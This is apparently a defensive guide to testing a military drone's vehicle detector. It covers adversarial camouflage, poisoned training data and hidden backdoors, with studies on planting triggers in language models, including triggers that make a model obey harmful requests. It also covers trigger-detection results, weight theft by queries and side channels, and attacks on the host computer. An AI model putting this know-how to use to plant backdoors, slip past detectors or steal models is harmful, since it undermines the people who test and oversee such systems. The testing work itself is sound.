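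To check whether fusion is helping, testers attack the camera and count the trucks the drone finds using both sensors, then switch the camera off and count again using the infrared sensor alone. If the drone finds more trucks without the camera, its fusion program is carrying the camera's error into the combined result. Testers should repeat the comparison by attacking the infrared sensor and then running the camera alone, and should run both versions by day and at night.

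### Would an enemy bother?

Sceptics think computed patterns will matter less in war than they do in laboratories. A pattern can stop working when the distance, the background or the detector changes. An enemy who knows nothing about the detector can still hide a truck from both people and software with a net, block the camera's view with smoke, or use a cheap decoy to make the other side waste a missile.

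The experiments partly support this view. Chen and colleagues' pattern lost most of its effect against the wrong background, and its success rate against other detectors ranged from 24 to 86 per cent. In Yan and colleagues' digital tests, a well-known patch from 2019 hid people from one detector in 48 per cent of cases and from several others in fewer than 7 per cent.

The main counterargument is that a trained detector can fail where a person would not. A truck under a draped net can't drive down an open road, and smoke shows observers where to look, but a truck with a painted roof can drive in plain view. If nobody watches the raw video, the enemy has to fool only the software, which it can do with foil, tape or paint.

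Some patterns also work on models they weren't designed for. Yan and colleagues' best clothing pattern, computed for one detector, hid people from seven others in 40 to 96 per cent of cases. A second pattern, computed for a different detector, succeeded in only 14 per cent of cases against the detector it fooled least often. In the radar simulation, reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues positioned to fool one model worked even better on another, with a success rate of 77 per cent. An enemy without the drone's weights therefore has a fair chance of success if it designs its attack using a public detector, though it can't predict the result without a test.

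Recent wars have provided more public evidence of older methods, such as decoys and jamming, than of attempts to deceive trained models. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Both sides in that war also routinely jam satellite navigation. The best-known case that may involve a trained model is from 2023, when Russia laid car tyres on parked bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tyres on an aircraft's wings as an example of something that makes a plane hard for computer-vision models to recognise.

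The tyres give some support to each argument. A person would still recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so if the tyres worked, they exploited a weakness in software. But people came up with the idea without an optimisation program. It is unclear from public accounts whether the tyres ever stopped a weapon.

Armed forces take computed patterns seriously enough to pay for research on them. The US Air Force's research office funded the radar study, and Chen and colleagues present their infrared panel as a way to help military equipment survive on the battlefield. Computed patterns may also merge with conventional camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes computed patterns in a fixed palette of colours, which is close to how armies design camouflage now, although it doesn't claim that the patterns work outdoors.

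DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a project called SABER in 2025 to attack military AI with physical, cyber and electronic techniques. Its officials said at the time that there was no way to assess deployed systems for vulnerability to such attacks, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

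The sceptics are probably right that an enemy will try nets, decoys and jamming first, so the test should include these. It should also include the computed pattern, because a drone may stay in service for decades and the National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to develop quickly, as network attacks did in the early 2000s. The digital part of the test also takes little work once testers have the weights.

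### From the computer to the range

Testers search digitally for patterns that fool the detector, using the version that will fly on the drone and a few hundred of the drone's own pictures of trucks. They run the search several times from different starting patterns, because a single run may get stuck on a weak one, and then test the best patterns on pictures that the search didn't use. They also compute a pattern on a public detector and try it on the drone's detector. The gap between the two results shows how much an enemy would gain by stealing the detector's weights.

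The team prints the best patterns and photographs them with the drone's own camera from a tower or crane. Projecting patterns onto a surface is quicker when there are many to compare, but it works best in dim light and is a poor guide to how painted patterns look in sunlight. Infrared patterns need foil, tape or cold packs, because ink may change a surface's colour without changing the heat it gives off. For radar, the team measures real reflectors in a shielded chamber. If the camera records colours differently from the simulation, the team corrects the simulation and searches for patterns again.

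**Hardware in the loop** means running the drone's real computer and software on the ground with recorded or simulated sensor data. This stage includes the frame scaling, converted model, fusion program and timing, which the digital search may have simplified. Testers can repeat a flight hundreds of times with different weather or fusion settings. To test attacks on the sensors' measurements, they put the real infrared camera in front of a heat source and feed false navigation signals to the receiver through a cable so the signals don't reach other aircraft.

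On the range, the drone flies over real trucks while a crew does its normal job. The most important controls are a plain sheet and a random pattern, both the same size as the computed pattern and in similar colours. The plain sheet shows the effect of covering part of the truck, and the random pattern shows the added effect of a busy surface. Bare trucks give the normal miss rate, and a standard camouflage net shows what the enemy could achieve without a computed pattern. The team should move the sheets between trucks and vary the order, so that one badly lit parking place doesn't distort the comparison. The crew shouldn't know which truck has which covering.

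Suppose the example drone makes 60 passes over each kind of truck, with these invented results:

| Truck | Passes on which the detector missed it | Passes on which the crew's report left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 4 | 1 |
| Plain sheet | 9 | 3 |
| Random pattern | 12 | 4 |
| Computed pattern | 39 | 13 |
| Camouflage net | 45 | 36 |

The detector missed 39 of the 60 trucks with the computed pattern (65 per cent) and 20 per cent of those with the random one, so the computation accounts for 27 of the 39 misses. The crew found two-thirds of those 39, and the final report included 47 of the 60 trucks, or 78 per cent. That meets the 75 per cent requirement set at the planning stage, although 60 passes are too few to be confident about such a narrow margin. The detector's miss rate of 65 per cent exceeds its limit of 40 per cent.

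The net did better than the pattern because it hid the trucks from the crew as well as from the detector. An enemy hiding a parked truck should therefore choose the net. The programme has to address both the detector missing trucks and the crew missing them, and a better detector might solve only the first problem.

### How a test can mislead

If a test reports only the result for the computed pattern, without a plain or random control, the result may reflect the effect of having any sheet on the roof. Even with controls, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Woo and Lee added simulated fog, rain and snow to their search for a roof pattern and concluded that this didn't help, because the resulting pattern lowered the detector's confidence by 54 per cent, compared with 73 per cent without the weather. But the same pattern left the detector with a precision of 4 per cent instead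 of 6, so by that measure it was slightly stronger. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results.

A drop in the detector's confidence doesn't always hide an object from the crew. If the example drone's detector normally gives a truck a score of 0.9, a pattern that cuts the score by a quarter lowers it to about 0.68. This is still above the 0.5 threshold, so the crew still sees a box around the truck. A commander needs to know how many trucks the detector missed, which the drop in confidence alone doesn't show.

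Physical results that are better than the digital ones are also suspect. Hu and colleagues' cold packs succeeded in 93 per cent of the physical trials against YOLOv3, but a digital pattern for the same detector succeeded only 62 per cent of the time on their main set of pictures. Real fabric and weather rarely help an attacker, so the physical trials, which were done at close range, were most likely easier.

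A large number of video frames can also give testers false confidence. Woo and Lee's street trial produced 5,225 frames, which at 25 frames a second is about three and a half minutes of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the trial contains far fewer than 5,225 independent observations.

An attack may fail because it was poorly built, even when the detector is vulnerable. Before testers conclude that a detector is robust, they should run the attack's search program with no limit on how much it can change each pixel. If it still can't hide a truck from the detector, the program is probably faulty. Testers also need an attack designed for the detector's defences.

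Finally, the headline success rate may come from a different device from the one being offered. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract a success rate of up to 91.55 per cent for switching patterns to suit the background. The electronic panel itself achieved 82 per cent among vegetation and 56 per cent in town. Fixed foil patterns, which the wearer would have to swap by hand, achieved 91 and 80 per cent in those two settings.

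## Testing for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

An enemy who can influence a detector's training can create a weakness in the model instead of having to search for one once it is finished. The enemy can also choose what triggers the weakness, such as a marking that is easy to paint and visible from 1,500 metres.

### Damage that shows and damage that hides

Crude poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Suppose someone at the example drone's labelling firm deletes the boxes around a third of the trucks in the training pictures. The detector is then trained to treat those trucks as background, so it gives all trucks lower confidence scores and misses 25 per cent of them instead of 6. The contractor would notice this in its first accuracy test, but might blame careless labelling.

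A backdoor is much harder to notice. This time the labeller picks 300 of the 50,000 training pictures, pastes a small orange cross onto the truck roofs in them, and deletes the boxes from those trucks only. The cross is the only consistent difference between trucks with boxes and trucks without them, so the detector learns to ignore trucks with an orange cross. It still finds other trucks as reliably as before. In the usual test on 500 vehicles it still misses about 30, and testing it on 5,000 wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of the test vehicles has the cross.

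*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that range from patches to colour filters over the whole picture. Some are ordinary objects, such as a red car. For these, the attacker changes only the labels, so a search for edited images finds nothing.

### The ways in

The example drone's contractor can't check every picture it gets from public collections, and anyone can publish more. Its labelling firm can change any label. The contractor trains the borrowed model further on its own aerial pictures, a much smaller set than the public one, so each labeller handles a larger share.

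The borrowed weights may already contain a backdoor that survives further training. In BadNets, the first experiments of this kind, a small visual mark made a classifier misread traffic signs. Reese and colleagues also describe attackers who edit the weights directly or hide the backdoor in the model's structure, for instance in the functions applied between its layers. Inspecting the training data would not reveal either of these attacks.

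Data gathered in the field is different because the enemy decides what the drone sees. The enemy can't edit the labels, but it may be able to poison the data without doing so. Researchers call poisoned data "clean-label" if a person checking it by hand would agree with every label, a definition that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also uses. Suppose the enemy paints its marking on sheds and wrecks, and the operator correctly labels them as not trucks. After retraining, the detector may treat the marking as evidence that something isn't a truck.

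Clean-label attacks are usually harder to carry out. If the marking appears on correctly labelled trucks, for example, the detector can recognise them by their ordinary features without learning anything about the marking.

### How little poison is enough

Contractors may assume that someone who controls a tiny share of the training data can't do much harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption on language models. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish.

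With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than the percentage. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

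The figure of 250 doesn't apply to pictures of trucks, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. But the result is a good reason not to treat any percentage of poisoned data as safe.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They added a white corner patch to 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. They then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, and the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. When they instead added the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2 per cent.

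Their explanation is that the poisoned pictures alone leave the cause unclear. The patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so the network can attribute the label 7 to either. The clean pictures show the same digits without the patch and with other labels, which leaves the patch as the likely cause. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

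Here $L$ is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value $q$, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

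In the corresponding experiment on a language model, the trigger was the name Michael and the planted behaviour was answering in German. The model answered in German in 0 per cent of cases without clean data and in 72 per cent with it. The formula is only a rough guide, because it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works without clean data. The experiments also used small models and poisoned data made by the researchers.

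Still, they expose a weakness in auditing each supplier separately. If a tester trains a trial model on each labelling firm's pictures and accepts every batch that produces a normal model, a batch could pass and still create a backdoor once the contractor mixes it with the other firms' pictures. Testers should therefore examine a model trained on the full mixture.

### One trigger in a million

Suppose testers know that the trigger is one of a million equally likely roof markings. If they try 10,000 of them, their chance of including the right one is 1 per cent. They would have to try 500,000 for a 50 per cent chance.

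Testers would also have to recognise the trigger when they found it. The example drone's detector misses 6 per cent of ordinary trucks, so if testers try each marking on one truck, about 600 of the 10,000 markings will appear on trucks the detector would have missed anyway. Testers would have to retry those markings on more trucks. A million is also a low estimate, because a grid of four by four squares in eight colours allows 8¹⁶ markings, or about 280 trillion.

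Detection programs do better because a partly correct trigger often has a partial effect. Suppose each of the million markings is a row of six squares, each in one of ten colours. If one correct square already lowers the detector's confidence slightly, testers can find the trigger in 60 trials by trying all ten colours in the first square, keeping the one that lowers confidence most, and repeating this for the other five squares.

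**Trigger inversion** applies this idea to every pixel at once. The program starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates which changes would lower the detector's confidence score for trucks, and adjusts the patch step by step. Testers use the same search to design evasion patterns, but here they check how small the resulting patch is. Hiding a truck from a clean detector usually takes a fairly large pattern, so a tiny one that works on nearly every truck is suspicious. Neural Cleanse, an early method, repeats the search for each class of object and compares the results.

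An attacker can remove the clue by adding training pictures with incomplete markings and correct labels, so that only the full marking triggers the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on language models that goes further by requiring two triggers in different places at the same time.

Text is harder to search because a program can't change one word gradually into another. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested three gradual search methods, which never recovered the planted trigger and instead found strings that break down a model's safeguards in general. Ranking a list of candidate strings by how well each one worked did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but this method can work only if the list includes the trigger.

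Some methods extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to make a language model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a trigger built around the word "deployment", but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester can try variations of such phrases by hand.

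**Weight analysis** examines a model's parameters without running the model. Testers collect many clean and backdoored models of the same design and train a second program to tell them apart by their parameters. The method is fast once they have the collection, but it gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor, with no trigger to show the contractor.

### What TrojAI measured

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to find out how well such methods work. Test teams, mainly at NIST, trained clean and backdoored models. Competing teams submitted detection programs, which ran on models those teams had not seen.

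The programme scored each detector by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares one weight-analysis method with the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues report for the same rounds.

| Models tested | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
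|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Models trained by trial and reward, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Models trained by trial and reward, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two object-detector rounds are the closest to the example drone. Weight analysis did very well in the first round, in 2022. About six months later, it did no better than guessing in the second, which had more varied triggers. The 2022 score would therefore have been a poor basis for buying the method. Trigger inversion remained more effective, but it needs far more computing for each model.

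For language models, the most successful method searched for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will often complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. The method can therefore try each word in the model's vocabulary as a starting point. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round and averaged 0.98 in a wider trial, compared with 0.61 for adapted trigger searches.

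These scores overstate how well the detectors work, because the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers ran the four best programs on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the worst result fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the effect varies. Weaker backdoors could still be useful to an attacker, since an enemy with many trucks might accept a marking that hides half of them.

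False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a trigger search can find a pattern that exploits one. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans.

A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms, because few delivered models are likely to contain a backdoor. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 delivered models have a backdoor, it will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm alone therefore justifies investigating a model but not rejecting it.

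Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it. Reese and colleagues say no one has yet solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features of a language model responded reliably to a trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the planted behaviour. Other features did suppress it.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

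All these detectors look for traces that a backdoor leaves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor can leave no trace that a practical program could find. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input very slightly.

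Their first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company builds a signature check into the model that overrides the normal answer when the fine details of an input form a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers has no feasible way to find such an input. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

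The second construction is hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's parameters are random and only the last layer is trained. The company uses the correct data and training program but rigs the random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A variant for another common type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy, high-dimensional data.

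Testing for backdoors can still be useful despite these two proofs. Both assume an attacker who controls how the model is built, rather than one who can only add pictures to the training data. The fully hidden version covers shallow networks with a random first layer, but the example drone's detector has many trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training of the whole network. The proofs also concern exact changes to the numbers a model receives, whereas an enemy on the ground would have to produce those changes with paint seen by a camera from a distance.

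An attacker who controls only the labels is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a set of labelled examples is enough to teach a model the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it. Kaneko tested this on four language models, with triggers hidden in sequences of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed the trigger rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's recognised it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50 per cent, so the backdoor was useless to the attacker as well.

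But the defender needs examples of the trigger. Testers who have never seen the orange cross have none, so their search is as hard as before. Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, when trucks have vanished from several recordings and analysts can collect the pictures.

Defenders may also be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper includes a method that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers, which works if the attacker's changes are smaller than the noise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that backdoors can be removed without first being detected in some other cases, depending on the model's task.

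### Checking the example drone's detector

Five checks cover different parts of the problem. All of them need access that the contract must secure, and the programme must repeat them for each retrained version.

The first is to trace where the data came from. Smith (2023) points out in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* that assessors generally have only documents at the start. The contractor should therefore record each picture's source, labeller and every later change. It should also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the list of hashes. Testers can then confirm that the pictures used in training are the ones that left the labelling firm.

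A signature shows only that nobody changed a file after signing it. If the labeller who deleted the boxes also signed the pictures, every signature will be valid. So a second person should relabel a random sample. With 300 altered pictures among 50,000, a sample of 500 has this chance of containing at least one:

$$1-(1-0.006)^{500}\approx 0.95$$

If the attacker altered only 30 pictures, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Relabelling also misses clean-label poison, including the painted sheds, because the labels are correct and the second person will agree with the first.

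A bill of materials lists a product's parts and their suppliers. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI system's bill of materials, to supplement the ordinary one for software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the guidance has seven clusters of elements. The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes, so a weapon programme that wants such a list should ask for it in the contract.

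For the example drone, the list should identify the file of borrowed weights by its hash, along with the image datasets, the labelling firm, the training and conversion software, and the version on each aircraft. If someone finds a backdoor in those public weights next year, the programme will know which drones to ground. But the list can't show that a part is clean, and a supplier may leave out sources it doesn't know about.

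Testers can check the contractor's defences by planting harmless poison in a copy of the training data. They might use it to teach a trial detector, which should never fly, to call a truck a bus when it has a green triangle on its roof. If the people who run the other checks aren't told, this shows whether the relabelling catches the false labels and whether the trigger search finds the triangle. Gaperon-8B's developers did something similar with a language model, planting a harmless Latin phrase that switches it from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied this trigger partly because harmful ones can affect a model's behaviour more widely.

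Because of what Clarke and colleagues found, the testers should mix the poison into the full training set. They should also include some weak backdoors. If they plant backdoors in 20 trial detectors and the search finds 18, its true success rate on backdoors of that kind is plausibly between 70 and 97 per cent. The exercise doesn't measure how well the search finds kinds of trigger that the testers didn't think of.

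Testers should start searching the real detector for triggers by trying likely candidates, such as markings that recur in the training pictures or signs that the enemy already paints on its vehicles. They then run trigger inversion on the weights, once to find patterns that hide trucks and once to find patterns that create false ones, and try the best patterns on the converted model used in flight. They may still miss a trigger that is weak, covers the whole scene, or needs a signal in both the camera and the infrared sensor.

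Finally, testers train a second detector on separate pictures and compare it with the contractor's. The comparison is most useful for judging the patterns that the search has found. Ordinary test pictures help little, because even two detectors without backdoors miss different trucks, and none of the pictures is likely to contain the trigger. Suppose one of the patterns hides trucks from the contractor's detector in 95 of 100 pictures but from the second detector in only 12. That points to a backdoor, and testers should look for the pattern in the contractor's training data. If the pattern hides trucks from both detectors, it is more likely a natural weakness, which an enemy could also exploit.

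The second detector must not start from the same borrowed weights, or both could contain the same backdoor. If the programme can't afford enough separate pictures, it can train several "student" models to imitate the contractor's detector and measure how much they differ from it. Reese and colleagues count this among TrojAI's most successful methods when data is scarce, though they found that such cases remain very difficult in theory, especially if the attacker used cryptography.

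## Testing for model theft and flaws in the host computer

An enemy can obtain a detector without interfering with its training, for example by copying it from a crashed aircraft. The enemy can also attack the computer that runs the model rather than the model itself. Many flaws that let an intruder change a model also let the intruder copy it.

### What captured hardware gives away

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three people. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the module in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said they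 could tell from the module's code what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack. The Insider reports that these included propane tanks.

The account of what the module contained comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia identified the hardware from photographs. Such finds are common, and some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. A year earlier, Ukraine had published the components of another Russian drone that picks its own targets and contains the same module (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

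A defender who has the target list knows what to hide and what to imitate with decoys, and can use the terrain images to help choose where to place guns. The weights would be even more useful, because they give a black-box attacker white-box access. A thief can also study a copy offline, outside the access controls and usage limits on the original, as the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. The enemy could try thousands of roof patterns without alerting anyone. A programme can cancel a captured radio key within hours, but it can't do the same with stolen weights, because all its other drones still use them.

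### Copying a model without its file

If the enemy can't read the model file on a captured drone, it may still be able to feed pictures into the drone's computer and record the answers. Some attacks recover the weights exactly from such answers. They work on networks built from units that output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold, and then rise in a straight line. The network's output $f$ therefore consists of straight pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the point where one unit switches on. An attacker can look for creases by sending three neighbouring inputs and calculating

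$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)$$

Here $x$ is an input and $\delta$ is a small change to it. The result is zero on a straight piece, but generally not at a crease. The attacker repeats this with many small changes around a crease and solves the resulting equations for the unit's weights, apart from their overall scale and sign. Further steps determine the scale and sign, and the attacker then moves on to the next layer.

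Until recently, such attacks on image networks worked only if the attacker knew the architecture (the type, size and arrangement of the layers). *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can work out the architecture from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights. The attack on the paper's smallest network took less than three minutes, but the attacker could see the raw score for every class. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) assumed that the attacker knows the architecture but sees only the final label. The last column below converts the query counts into the time that the example drone's computer would need at 30 pictures a second.

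| Attack | Network | Attacker sees | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two small convolutional layers and a final stage | All raw scores | 1.5 million | 14 hours |
| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 16 units | Label only | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers of 16 units | Label only | 106 billion | 112 years |

Ito and colleagues' copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of inputs. Those inputs were random noise instead of real pictures, but the recovered weights were also almost exact. However, the networks had only about 14,000 parameters, and a vehicle detector has millions. The attack also requires the freedom to send any numbers as input and high-precision arithmetic, whereas the example drone runs a rounded 8-bit model. Exact recovery through queries is therefore not yet a realistic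 threat to the drone.

Imitating the detector takes much less effort. The thief collects pictures, records the detector's output for each one, and trains a new model to reproduce those outputs. Confidence scores make this easier than labels alone because each output carries more information, according to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026). The paper also treats the number of queries as inseparable from the quality of the copy, so testers should report both.

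On the example drone, the thief may not need any queries. The storage card holds mission video and the detector's boxes, which together are a ready-made training set. The thief can also start from the same public weights the contractor used.

A third way to steal a model is to measure the chip while it runs. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called BarraCUDA on the Jetson Nano, an older relative of the module found in Zaporizhzhia. The attackers used a probe near the processor to record its electromagnetic emissions about 15 million times over ten days, while it processed inputs they had chosen. For each weight, they guessed several values, predicted how the emissions would vary if each guess was right, and kept the value that best matched the recordings. They needed physical access to the device and had to know the model's architecture. Encrypting the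 stored model file would not have stopped them, because the chip has to use the unencrypted weights when it runs the model.

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues stole a model's weights without needing to keep the device it ran on. They altered the hardware of a wireless device so that its normal transmissions secretly carried the weights, which a nearby receiver reassembled. The attack worked on four different models. An enemy would have to tamper with the drone's electronics before delivery, so this attack belongs in supply-chain testing.

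### Recovering facts about the training data

Smith and colleagues describe two ways to learn about training data by querying a model. Model inversion reconstructs features of the data, and membership inference determines whether a particular example was in the training set. Membership inference usually works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. An enemy might try it on a detector, using a commercial satellite picture of one of its own bases. If the detector seemed unusually confident about that picture, the enemy could suspect that the other side had studied the base.

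To test this on the example drone, testers take 1,000 training pictures and 1,000 pictures from the same flights that the contractor held back from training. They set a limit that the model's confidence exceeds on only 1 per cent of the held-back pictures. If it also exceeds the limit on about 1 per cent of the training pictures, the attack is no better than guessing. If it does so on 30 per cent, the model is leaking information about its training data. Both sets must come from the same flights, or the test might only measure a difference in weather.

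This test has fairly low priority for the drone because a captor who can read the card already has real mission video, and a plain list of class names may reveal more than weeks of querying the model.

### Attacking the computer underneath

An attacker can subvert a model by editing configuration files or the data pipeline, without what Smith and colleagues call "more sophisticated means". On the example drone, a roof pattern takes weeks to design, has to go on every truck, and still fails on many passes. An intruder on the onboard computer could do similar damage by changing one line. Raising the detection threshold might make the crew suspicious, but swapping the red and blue values in each frame before it reaches the detector would be subtler. Suppose the swap raises the miss rate from 6 to 20 per cent. The operator's video would still look normal, because it comes from a separate copy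 of the frame.

Editing the settings is easier than designing patterns only for someone who is already inside the system, but testers can try a dozen edits in an afternoon, so they should do so before spending weeks on patterns. They should also check where the settings are stored. Some systems keep them in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts, and a hash check of the configuration files would not cover those.

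Loading a model file can also be dangerous. Python programs have long saved models in the pickle format, which contains instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer that opens the file carries out those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and descriptions of them. Testers can add a harmless instruction to a model file, such as one that creates an empty text file, and send it through the contractor's usual import process. If the text file appears, an attacker could have used a downloaded model to take over the server. Files compiled for a particular chip may also contain executable code, so the drone should verify an update's signature before loading it.

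Ground systems that run models for several users often rely on an inference server, a program that receives inputs over a network and returns the model's answers. In August 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz showed that an attacker without an account could combine several flaws in Nvidia's Triton, a widely used inference server, to take control of it. Nvidia released a fix. Ordinary vulnerability scans can find old versions of such software if testers include the machine-learning libraries and their dependencies.

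Rowhammer, a more exotic attack, causes memory faults. A program accesses certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card (GPU) of the kind that runs many AI models. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five well-known image models by 56 to 80 per cent. The bit was the highest in the exponent of a 16-bit weight. Flipping it multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers are less vulnerable, because one flip can change them by at most half their range.

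The attack assumed that error correction was off, and Nvidia recommended turning it on. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips and also defeated error correction. With error correction on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. The team also took control of the host computer. There is no patch, and a complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

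Memory faults can also lead to model theft. The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) uses flipped bits to gain read and write access to all of a GPU's memory. Attackers used it to extract the weights of language models, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026).

All three attacks require the attacker's program to be running on the GPU already. On the example drone, an intruder with that access could edit the threshold directly. The danger is greater on a contractor's rented training servers, or on a command-post computer that runs software from several suppliers. Testers should find out which GPUs these machines use, who shares them, and whether anyone would notice a sudden rise in corrected errors, which can signal an attack.

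### Changes made by compression

The contractor compresses the detector for the drone by replacing each weight $w$ with a whole number $q$ from 0 to 255:

$$w\approx w_{\min}+s\,q,\qquad s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{255}$$

The step size $s$ depends on the smallest and largest weights in the group. If they run from −0.5 to 0.5, the step is about 0.004 and rounding changes a weight by at most 0.002. If someone changes one weight to 8, the step grows to 0.033 and every other weight in the group becomes about eight times less precise. Before rounding, the altered model could still pass its tests if that one weight multiplies a signal that is nearly always zero.

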